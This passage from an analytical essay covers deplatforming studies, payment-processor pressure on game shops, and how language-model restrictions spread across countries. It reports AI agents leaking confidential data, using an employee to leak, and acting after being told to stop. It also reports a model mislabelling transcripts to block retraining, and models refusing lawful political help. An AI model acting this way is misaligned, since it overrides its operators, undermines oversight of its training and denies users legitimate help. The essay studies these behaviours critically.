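If the toxic share of all posts rose by 42 per cent while the number of posts fell by 55 per cent, there would be about 36 per cent fewer toxic posts. That is an improvement if the harm comes from how many such posts people see, but perhaps not if it comes from a few members who become more willing to act on them. The fall in activity may not have lasted. In the study's fitted trend, The_Donald's daily posts return to about their Reddit level by the end of the 120 days, but that recovery depends on a jump in posting in the weeks after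 a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

Banned users who move to another site can also change it for the people already there. By Ahmed's count, Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after it. The share that mentioned moving from one site to the other fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent, although the number rose from about 7 to about 260. Anyone using that share to measure migration would have wrongly concluded that it was declining.

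Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six Voat communities about ordinary subjects such as video games, technology and funny pictures. The communities' average toxicity score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, while the score for Reddit's equivalent of the funny-pictures community stayed about the same. In most months, fewer than 5 per cent of newcomers became central members, so the newcomers seem to have changed the communities through their numbers.

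However, the bans may not have caused the rise in toxicity, which happened gradually, without a jump after each ban. Tomašević and colleagues also had to count everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, whether or not they came from Reddit. Voat advertised its lack of rules, so it might have become more toxic anyway. Its technology community was hardly more toxic than Reddit's. The researchers call their results descriptive.

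### When a whole platform disappears

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, on 11 January 2021, five days after rioters attacked the US Capitol. Parler returned on another host six weeks later. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites instead. All of them had agreed to let a research company track their browsing.

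Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktop computers and 17.6 points on phones. But their chance of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, rose by 10.9 points on desktop computers and 15.9 points on phones. Their overall use of fringe sites did not fall significantly.

The Parler result looks worse than the Reddit results partly because it counts people who only read, whereas the Reddit studies counted posts. It probably also matters that Parler's users could switch the same day to established sites with similar content, while the Incels organisers had to build a site and persuade people to come.

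Banning one user may also lead others to use different platforms. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, tracked 12,400 American Twitter users after Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021. Their use of alternative sites immediately rose by about 6 per cent, but the increase then faded, and those who took up the new sites did not necessarily use Twitter any less. It was mainly readers of right-leaning news who moved to alternative social networks. Wei and Yang tried to rule out the Capitol attack as the cause by making the same comparison for YouTube, which banned Trump later. But Parler went offline only three days after Twitter's ban, so some of the new arrivals at other sites may have been looking for a replacement for Parler.

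The evidence suggests that banning individual celebrities reduces the overall attention they receive online (*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, 2024). Banned people seem to lose their casual audience more reliably than their committed followers. The evidence that bans make those followers more extreme is weaker, since Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found this in only one of the two communities they studied.

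### Rules for people who never joined

On 11 July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian anti-pornography group, asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". Developers who sell on Steam must now meet the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Later that month a much smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from its search pages.

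In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained why it had gone further than Steam. Steam approves every game before selling it, so its staff knew which ones to remove. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than 2 million pages and could not rely on developers' own labels. It also felt less able to resist, because without PayPal it could not pay many of its developers. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'* reported that itch.io had hidden games with adult or suggestive themes as well as pornography. In April, before hiding these games, itch.io had banned the one that prompted the campaign.

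It is hard to tell who made the decision. Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases (*Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, 2025). Valve, which owns Steam, disputed this in a statement quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks, and had not spoken to Valve despite its request. When Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell legal games, they rejected this, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

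Both companies could be telling the truth. Mastercard may have written a general rule and left banks and processors to guess how strictly to apply it. A processor that is too lenient could lose access to the card network, but one that is too strict loses only some fees. Craswell and Calfee's work on uncertain legal standards predicts this kind of caution, and each company in the chain had a reason to add more.

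As a result, people who had no contract with Mastercard could no longer buy some games on Steam, even in countries where those games were legal. No court had examined the complaint. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* found that Collective Shout had based its count of "hundreds of rape and incest games" on labels added by users. The organisations that signed its letter did not say whether they had checked.

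### Why dependence carries a rule further than market size

In September 2026, Steam began asking Australians to prove their age with a credit card (Parreno, 2026, *Steam Uses Credit Cards For Age Verification In Australia*). Because the check was a response to national law, Steam could apply it to Australian users alone. A payment company's objection is much harder to confine to one country.

Suppose a game shop earns €10 million a year, including €300,000 from games that a payment company dislikes. A country that accounts for 5 per cent of sales can cost the shop at most €500,000 by blocking it, and the shop can satisfy that country by hiding the games there, which costs about €15,000. But if the payment company handles 60 per cent of sales, it can threaten €6 million, nearly all of it from games it doesn't object to. Even a one in ten chance of losing that much is an expected loss of €600,000,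 twice what the disputed games earn. Hiding the games in one country would not help if the payment company objects to the shop selling them anywhere.

If another company could take over nearly all the payments, the shop would lose only €300,000 by switching. The same one in ten risk would then mean an expected loss of €30,000, and the shop could afford to keep the games. The payment company's power depends on how hard it is to replace, whereas Bradford's account of the Brussels effect starts from the size of the market.

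App stores have similar power over services that people use mainly on their phones. In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr from its App Store after images of child sexual abuse got past Tumblr's filters. Within weeks Tumblr announced a ban on most adult content and applied it to its website as well as its app. Wei and Yang cite research showing that Tumblr then lost traffic and users.

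Parler limited some of the effect of Apple's rules to iPhones. Apple had also removed Parler's app in January 2021, and let it back that spring after Parler agreed to moderate more. On iPhones, Parler then hid posts that its software labelled as hate, but it left them available elsewhere. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users became less toxic after Parler changed its rules, although they also shared more links to questionable sources. Some people may have left for other fringe sites.

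Companies also share their judgments about particular files. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members keep a common database of hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from an image or video, and some kinds change little when somebody crops or compresses the file. If one company labels a video as terrorist propaganda, it can add its hash to the database, and other companies can check new uploads against it. Each company decides what to do about a match.

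A small company without its own specialists may simply delete whatever matches. The person who posted the video may never have used the platform that labelled it, and would have to appeal to a company that may not know why it was labelled. This is less of a concern with images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere, than with footage that one person posts as propaganda and another posts as evidence of a war crime. Outsiders cannot tell from a hash what the original file showed, so there is little public evidence of how often mistakes spread this way.

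### Words that people coin to avoid filters

Many TikTok users believe that the app hides videos containing words such as "suicide" and "kill", so they say "unalive" instead. They also write "seggs" for sex and "corn" for porn. Some of this vocabulary has spread to places without a filter. In 2024 the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle displayed a sign saying that the musician Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself", and changed it after complaints. The linguist Adam Aleksic reports in *Algospeak* (2025) that schoolchildren have used "unalive" in essays about Hamlet.

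These anecdotes do not show how many people say "unalive" offline or where they learned it. The word is also older than TikTok, since a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon used it in a joke about a character who could not bring himself to say "kill". Its popularity does not prove that TikTok suppresses the ordinary words. People may avoid them only because they have heard that it does, in which case a rumour of enforcement has been enough to change how they speak.

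Someone who says "unalive" at dinner is still talking about suicide, and has adopted a way around the platform's supposed rule rather than the rule itself. If people came to feel that "suicide" was too upsetting a word to say anywhere, that would be closer to norm spillover. Teachers and doctors may be able to tell whether that is happening, but the examples so far don't show whether it is.

### When people can leave

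The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain. People outside a platform have little say in its rules, so they depend mostly on being able to avoid them.

How easily a group or business can carry on after a platform excludes it depends on what it has to replace. A banned Reddit community needs a new website, which is cheap to set up but may struggle to attract newcomers. Parler needed a new host and was offline for six weeks. A shop that card companies will not serve has to persuade its customers to pay another way, and many will buy from a competitor instead.

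It also helps if others leave at the same time. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites research showing that each departure can make a site less attractive to those who remain, which can lead more people to leave. People who have to leave alone may settle for a worse alternative. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied Gettr, a smaller network popular with the American right, and compared users who had been banned from Twitter with similar users who could still use it. The banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay, but otherwise the groups looked alike. Even a good alternative may not last. Voat, for example, closed in December 2020 for lack of money.

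An AI with a narrow remit could therefore have anywhere from a small to a large effect on outsiders, depending on how easily they can do without what it controls. The night watchman would be an extreme case, because nobody could leave it.

By 1 August 2025, itch.io was putting free adult games, which did not need a payment company, back in its search pages, as GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported. Paid adult games had to wait while the shop negotiated with its payment companies and looked for others that would support them. Stripe, one of its existing payment companies, had refused to support some adult content.

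## Language models that carry one jurisdiction's rules into others

Itch.io knew which companies objected to its games and could look for other companies to work with, but a business that builds a product on someone else's language model may not know it came with any rules. If a Chinese developer trains a model to avoid certain political subjects, and a firm in Nairobi uses that model in a homework app, Kenyan pupils may get evasive answers because of a Chinese regulation that doesn't apply in Kenya. Whether this happens depends largely on which part of the system contains the rule.

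### Where a rule can sit

Developers can restrict a language model in four ways. They can choose the text it learns from, or fine-tune it, which means training it further to favour some answers over others. They can also write system instructions, which the model receives before the user's message, and add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them.

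The choice of training text and the fine-tuning both affect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs a downloaded model gets the rules trained into its weights, but supplies their own system instructions and filters.

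| Where the rule sits | Can the developer vary it by country? | Does it come with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Only by training another model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Usually only by maintaining another version | Yes |
| System instructions | Easily | No |
| Filters | Easily | No |

A developer can switch a filter on for one country and leave it off elsewhere, as with a geoblock. A second set of weights is a separate product, like a second model of car. Developers could also train a model to follow a rule only when its system instructions place the user in a particular country. The rule would then apply only there, as long as whoever ran the model gave the user's country correctly.

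A rule can get into the training text without any developer choosing it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Mohamed Ahmed and Jeffrey Knockel that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in mainland China's simplified characters. The models did not avoid them when users wrote in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The likely cause is that censors had already removed those topics from much of the simplified Chinese text on the web.

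Restrictions can also affect work unrelated to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to models from several countries. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Mentions of the Hong Kong protests triggered refusals even for companies outside China. Chinese models refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, and the models from other countries never refused. Whether a model refused also depended on which service the researchers used to reach it, which suggests that filters caused at least some of the refusals.

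Some restrictions are in a model's weights. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the downloadable version of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, censored its answers to 74 per cent of a set of prompts about Chinese politics. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 has restrictions both in its weights and outside them, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart in models whose weights are secret.

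*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "censorship leakage" for when other companies build products on DeepSeek's free weights and pass on its restrictions without their users knowing. Restrictions can also spread without the weights, because developers often train a new model on an older one's answers. Ali Naseh and colleagues found that models trained this way on answers from DeepSeek's R1 also had its restrictions.

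### One request set in three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined the political activities that models refuse to help with. They tested four models from American companies, four from Chinese companies, and two small models with downloadable weights, one from each country. Each received 216 requests from "an ordinary citizen" about 18 subjects, such as the minimum wage or rules for public assembly.

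Every request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition, strike or public meeting, and half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. All the activities were peaceful and lawful.

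The table gives the percentage of English-language requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small, downloadable | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

After adjusting for other differences between requests, Liu and colleagues estimated the Chinese models' gap between requests about China and those about a foreign democracy at 62 percentage points. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave detailed advice on running a petition in Canada. When asked about Chinese cities instead, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

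How likely these models are to refuse therefore depends on which country the request is about. Someone in Paris who wants help with a petition in Wuhan is likely to get a refusal, while someone in Wuhan who asks about Toronto will probably get help. Outside China, this most affects emigrants, journalists and others interested in Chinese politics. A Kenyan organising a strike in Nairobi is less likely to get a refusal, although the Chinese models still refused about a quarter of the requests set in foreign democracies, while the American models refused none.

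The pattern also resembles what political scientists have found on Chinese social media, where censors have often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. A request to organise others raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while opposition to the government raised it by 15.0. The models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise in support of the government, but only 41.7 per cent of requests to criticise it alone. For apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, a request to organise others raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

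Still, the models refused two fifths of requests for solitary criticism, far more than the social media research would predict. Confusion alone does not explain this, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as not organising anyone 95.2 per cent of the time. Developers may have made the restriction too broad because they were unsure what regulators would punish, as Craswell and Calfee's theory predicts. General safety training or the training text could also explain the refusals, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

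In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29.2 points. The gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank by 42.4 points, to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected, recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23.0 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2.2 per cent in English. Counting them as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it stays smaller than in English. The coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary.

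Anyone who counts only refusals may therefore mistake a change in the form of a restriction for its removal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found something similar in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer Alibaba model. The model answered all 16 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, but two of the answers were short, official-sounding scripts and the rest strongly favoured the Chinese government's account.

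### Whether this kind of control is new

Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that earlier information control was "jurisdictionally bounded". In their account, a government could make a domestic company censor its service, but "the restriction did not travel with the technology". In 2016, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that the Chinese messaging app WeChat kept filtering the messages of people who had signed up with a mainland phone number, even after they switched to a foreign one. But WeChat's owner ran that filter and could have turned it off, which nobody can do for model weights that strangers have already copied.

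The experiment does not show that this happened with the refusals it measured. Liu and colleagues could not tell which layer caused the refusals, and they counted blocks by a company's filters as refusals by the model. The small downloadable models also refused more often when a request concerned China, but there were only two. The tests of Qwen's downloaded weights are better evidence that restrictions can carry over to other jurisdictions, though they used different prompts.

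The experiment also does not show that Chinese law caused the refusals, because the Chinese and American models differ in their training text and design as well as in the law their developers obey. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out the two most permissive American models.

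If Chinese law is the cause, developers are probably responsible for the spread abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and do not require developers to restrict the models they offer elsewhere. A developer that uses the same weights everywhere extends the rules abroad because a second version would cost more, as in Frankenreiter's model.

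### Politicians and Taiwan

Noels and colleagues tested a simpler kind of request, asking 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3 per cent were refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when asked about Russian ones. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

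The tendency to refuse questions about domestic politics is therefore not limited to authoritarian countries, but many of the models didn't show it. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, although it left out more of what other models said about them. Noels and colleagues counted a detail as missing from a model's answer if the model omitted it and at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned it. Because most of the models were Western, this method may exaggerate how much the non-Western models left out. Only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any detail about crimes that met the 80 per cent threshold.

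Noels and colleagues also tried to work out which layer was responsible. They attributed error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and refusals in varied wording to fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while the Russian models often gave stock replies. A stock reply suggests a filter but doesn't prove there is one, because fine-tuning can also teach a model to repeat the same reply.

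Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country and who governs it, in English and in traditional Chinese characters. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini, passed every question in both languages. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every one. The French company Mistral's model passed four in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese company MiniMax's model, which passed five in Chinese and six in English.

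Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the marking followed Taiwan's position. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the island's sovereignty and avoid phrases such as "province of China". An answer that neutrally set out both sides' claims could fail. Most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, so a low score does not necessarily mean a model was repeating Beijing's line.

The differences between languages are also weaker than Ko suggests. Ko counts 15 of the 17 models as inconsistent, but five models have the same results in both languages in the published scores, leaving 12. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English, a difference Ko calls statistically significant. With so few questions, an exact version of the same test gives a 12.5 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large, well above the usual 5 per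 cent threshold.

Ko suspects that Chinese developers deliberately trained their models to persuade English speakers. Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models openly refused questions about China more often in English. But Ko's only examples besides DeepSeek Chat are two models whose scores differ by a single question, and MiniMax did slightly better in English. Traditional characters may also have steered the models towards Taiwanese text. The test supports the conclusion that the language of a question can matter, but it provides little evidence about anyone's intentions.

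### American and European rules abroad

American developers also apply their own rules worldwide, and some of these rules forbid lawful activities. In January 2024 OpenAI said it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, which are legal in democracies. Anthropic had a similar ban, which it relaxed in 2025. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, contains "red-line principles" that apply to every use. One of them rules out mass surveillance, even if a country's parliament has authorised it.

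OpenAI, an American company, made that red line, and people in other countries cannot vote on it, though many people will think it is right. Unlike the Chinese restrictions, it is a rule that OpenAI publishes and could legally change.

American models also refused 22.9 per cent of Liu and colleagues' requests set in China, and almost none of the others. Asking for help organising others raised their refusal rate by about 7 percentage points if the activity supported the government and about 22 if it opposed it. For Chinese models, the increases were 30 and 24 points respectively. The American models distinguished more sharply between helping a government's supporters and helping its opponents. They may have refused in order to protect users from arrest, or they may have learned the caution from their training text.

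A developer's home country explains only some of these differences. SpeechMap, which tests whether models will write contentious speech, scored xAI's Grok 4.20 at 98.2 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 62.6 per cent when it did not. The same American company made both versions, so American law cannot explain the gap. The French company Mistral ranked first among developers for willingness to help, which counts against any simple claim that European models export Europe's stricter speech laws.

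*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how OpenAI adapts its models to particular countries. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that drew on the local curriculum, and was discussing similar pilots elsewhere. OpenAI allows local versions to differ in language and tone, but not in the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything the law requires it to add.

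This policy would keep national rules in the outer layers and make them visible, whereas the deflections in Liu and colleagues' Chinese tests were hard to notice. But it is only a promise, and its disclosure commitment covers OpenAI's own consumer products, not everything other companies build on its models. The red lines would also still apply everywhere, as they are meant to. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A short list of red lines is compatible with that, though any worldwide list involves some moral judgement.

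### Agents that report wrongdoing unasked

A model working as an agent can send emails, edit files and contact the authorities, as well as refuse to help. If its training has also given it a strong sense of right and wrong, it may enforce a norm without being asked.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would report wrongdoing to outsiders, using Petri, a tool in which one AI puts another through simulated situations. The model under test worked for an invented organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising documents, and some of the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing. A judge model then scored from 0 to 1 how far it had gone towards reporting this to outsiders. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. These averages are not the share of runs in which a model reported something.

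All seven models scored much lower when their instructions did not give them freedom to act on their own, and GPT-5 fell below 0.05. Some models tried to report plainly harmless things, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or clean water in the sea. Anthropic suggested that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

*How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes SnitchBench, programmer Theo Browne's test of how readily models contact the authorities or the press when given evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic had reported that Claude 4 might do this if instructed to take the initiative, and Willison thinks the test helps show that the problem is less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

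Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that leaks were rare in a scenario where nobody suggested leaking. An AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and its managers had told the agent to drop the matter. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs. Six other models each did so once in 20 runs and six never did, for a total of 9 leaks in 260 runs (3.5 per cent). Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models. Even a model that never leaked could have a true rate as high as 16 per cent, by the paper's statistical method.

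Those figures leave out agents that get a person to leak the information for them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the company had blocked such messages. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a frightened junior employee, laid out ways she could make it public, and helped her word a post that would look like an innocent question. It also warned her about the risks and told her she did not have to act.

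In another scenario, the founder of a failing company had paid himself $35,000 and hidden this from investors. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped with the cover-up. In one run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. OpenAI's rules forbid both responses, and specifically bar a model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". The model was supposed to refuse to help and take no further action.

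Lynch and colleagues searched for alarming behaviour and adjusted their scenarios until they found it, so the rates cannot be used to predict what happens in real offices. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) quotes Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, as saying that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Even so, the results are good evidence that telling an agent to stop does not always confine it to its task.

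Lynch and colleagues also found that models enforced norms when given the very narrow job of labelling whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of attempts. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it did so in 16.7 per cent.

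The model was authorised only to describe what another AI had done, but it used that role to try to change how future AIs would behave. A stricter definition of the label cut its error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, mainly because it then usually returned no valid label. Models from other developers had error rates of only 1.1 to 14.4 per cent under the original definition, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

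### From a model's answers to people's behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence is about what models produce. None of the tests measured whether people abroad learned less about Chinese politics, gave up on a petition or adopted a developer's idea of what they should not discuss. Even Jenny was a character played by another AI, so her decision to post does not show that an agent could persuade a real employee.

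There is reason to expect some effect on users. The political scientist Margaret Roberts has argued that censorship in China works largely by making information inconvenient to find, because most people will not make much effort to get it. A model's refusal may have the same effect, although a user who notices it can ask a different model. A user who gets a subtly one-sided answer has no reason to look elsewhere.

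Maurice Jakesch and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2023, in an experiment with 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions, measured afterwards, had moved towards it. The experiment involved a single session on a subject that few people feel strongly about, and the assistant made suggestions instead of refusing requests. It shows that a slanted model can shift its users' opinions, but not that any country's rules have yet changed what people elsewhere believe or do.

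## Ways to confine an enforcing AI's reach, and what outsiders are owed

### Rules that apply only in some places

A filter that varies by location can keep one country's rule from affecting a model's users in other countries. X, Elon Musk's social network, promised something like this in January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the EU and California were investigating.

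X's statement, as DW quotes it, contained two restrictions on Grok. The restriction on editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing applied to all users and did not mention location, while the restriction on generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear depended on where the user was. Pressure from a few governments therefore produced a worldwide rule for editing and a rule for generation that varied by country, although the resulting images can look much the same. Some news reports blurred this distinction. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Grok would stop editing photos in this way where the law forbids it.

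Neither restriction covered every way of using Grok. Kurtenbach reports that the morning after the announcement, free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them. It did so for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures. The test totals combine the two countries, so they do not show whether British users faced a stricter block than Americans.

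A working geoblock keeps a firm from applying one country's rule to all its users, so the rule doesn't spread to other countries through the product. Other legislatures can still copy the rule, and users might get around the block with a VPN, as LBC pointed out about X's block.

A location-based block also depends on whose location it checks. If a man in Texas makes a degrading picture of a woman in Leeds, a block that checks only his location won't stop him, even though British law is meant to protect her. Protecting her would mean applying a British rule to a Texan. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists several places whose law an AI system might follow, including those of its servers, its developer, its user and the people its actions affect, and asks who has the authority to choose among them. It suggests that a system could work out which law applies from geolocation, information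 about the user and contracts, then look up the rules in a regularly updated database. That may work for an AI that gives tax advice, but an AI image editor seldom has information about where the person in a photo lives.

### A closed list and a separate interpreter

Defining an enforcer's remit as a closed list of acts helps keep the remit from growing. But a list can lag behind new threats, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its inspectors' routine work depends largely on schedules that name particular chemicals. Companies can tell from the schedules what will lead to an inspection. However, governments added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, the year after somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury.

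A night watchman with a closed list would also miss new weapons, and adding a duty to stop "anything similar" would make its remit open-ended again. Its founders could copy the treaty's compromise. The watchman would monitor only what was on the list, and could act against an unlisted danger only after a separate body agreed that the general ban covered it. Waiting for that agreement would slow it down in the emergencies where speed matters most.

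A separate interpreter can widen a remit, as the European Court of Justice did, and may take decades to limit it again. The US Constitution lists Congress's powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states, and leaves the courts to enforce the limits. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let the government penalise an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even if he used the extra on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. The Court next struck down a law for exceeding the commerce power in 1995, in a case about guns near schools. Interpreters who wanted the watchman to succeed could stretch "aggression" as far as the Court stretched "commerce". They would be more likely to refuse if the countries that feared the watchman's power had chosen some of them.

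Even if the list never grew, that would not stop outsiders from reacting. Countries would still bargain differently once war was impossible, and people could move to whatever the list left out.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that loyally follow their government's instructions but refuse any act that would breach a designated treaty. If the treaty defined an enforcing AI's remit, the AI would refuse orders to exceed it, even from its own government.

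The agent would reason through the treaty in writing before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it. It would look for provisions the plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a body set up by the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and, if that was higher than the treaty allowed, refuse and perhaps suggest another way to reach the goal. Doing this for every act would take a lot of computation, so agents might reserve it for doubtful cases or reuse other agents' reasoning about similar ones.

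An acceptable level of risk is hard to set because small risks add up over many actions. Suppose the treaty lets an agent act if the chance of a breach is below 5 per cent. A government whose agents take 1,000 actions a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of a breach, should expect about 40 breaches a year, even if every agent followed its instructions. The treaty would also need a limit on total risk, or a much lower threshold for serious acts.

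The proposal tries to replace a check that governments lose when they use AI agents instead of officials. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may worry about foreign sanctions or a later prosecution. A purely loyal agent would have none of these restraints. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

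It is uncertain whether the agents would reason honestly about the treaty. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, but did not use it to reach their answers, relying instead on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people could also lead it to prefer strained readings that favour its own government. The treaty's members might not mind how an agent reasoned as long as it kept reaching answers they all accepted. They could test it until they were satisfied, but they would also have to verify that each government was still running the version they had tested.

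The proposal covers agents that governments deploy, not those of private companies. It acknowledges that a government might evade the treaty by giving the forbidden task to another department's agents, if the treaty did not cover those agents. An official could also do the task by hand. The treaty would restrict only what the agents did, so it would not prevent displacement or changes in bargaining power.

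It might even create a new spillover. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that medium-sized powers could require AI agents to meet certain standards as a condition of access to their markets. Developers elsewhere might then build those standards into all their agents, which is how the Brussels effect works.

### Inspectors that answer one question

An enforcer that watches everything can frighten people who are doing nothing wrong. Structured transparency is meant to let an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing more. A sniffer dog comes close. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that a dog's sniff of a suitcase was not a search, partly because it revealed only whether the suitcase contained illegal drugs. Forethought hopes structured transparency would help keep its nightwatchmen within their code.

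*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into five parts. For an AI that checks whether a biology laboratory is making a banned virus, input privacy means the AI can use the laboratory's records without exposing them to anyone. Output privacy means nobody can work out other secrets from the AI's answer. Input verification shows that the records are genuine, and output verification shows that the AI computed its answer correctly. Flow governance ensures that nobody can change the question, or who receives the answer, without following an agreed procedure.

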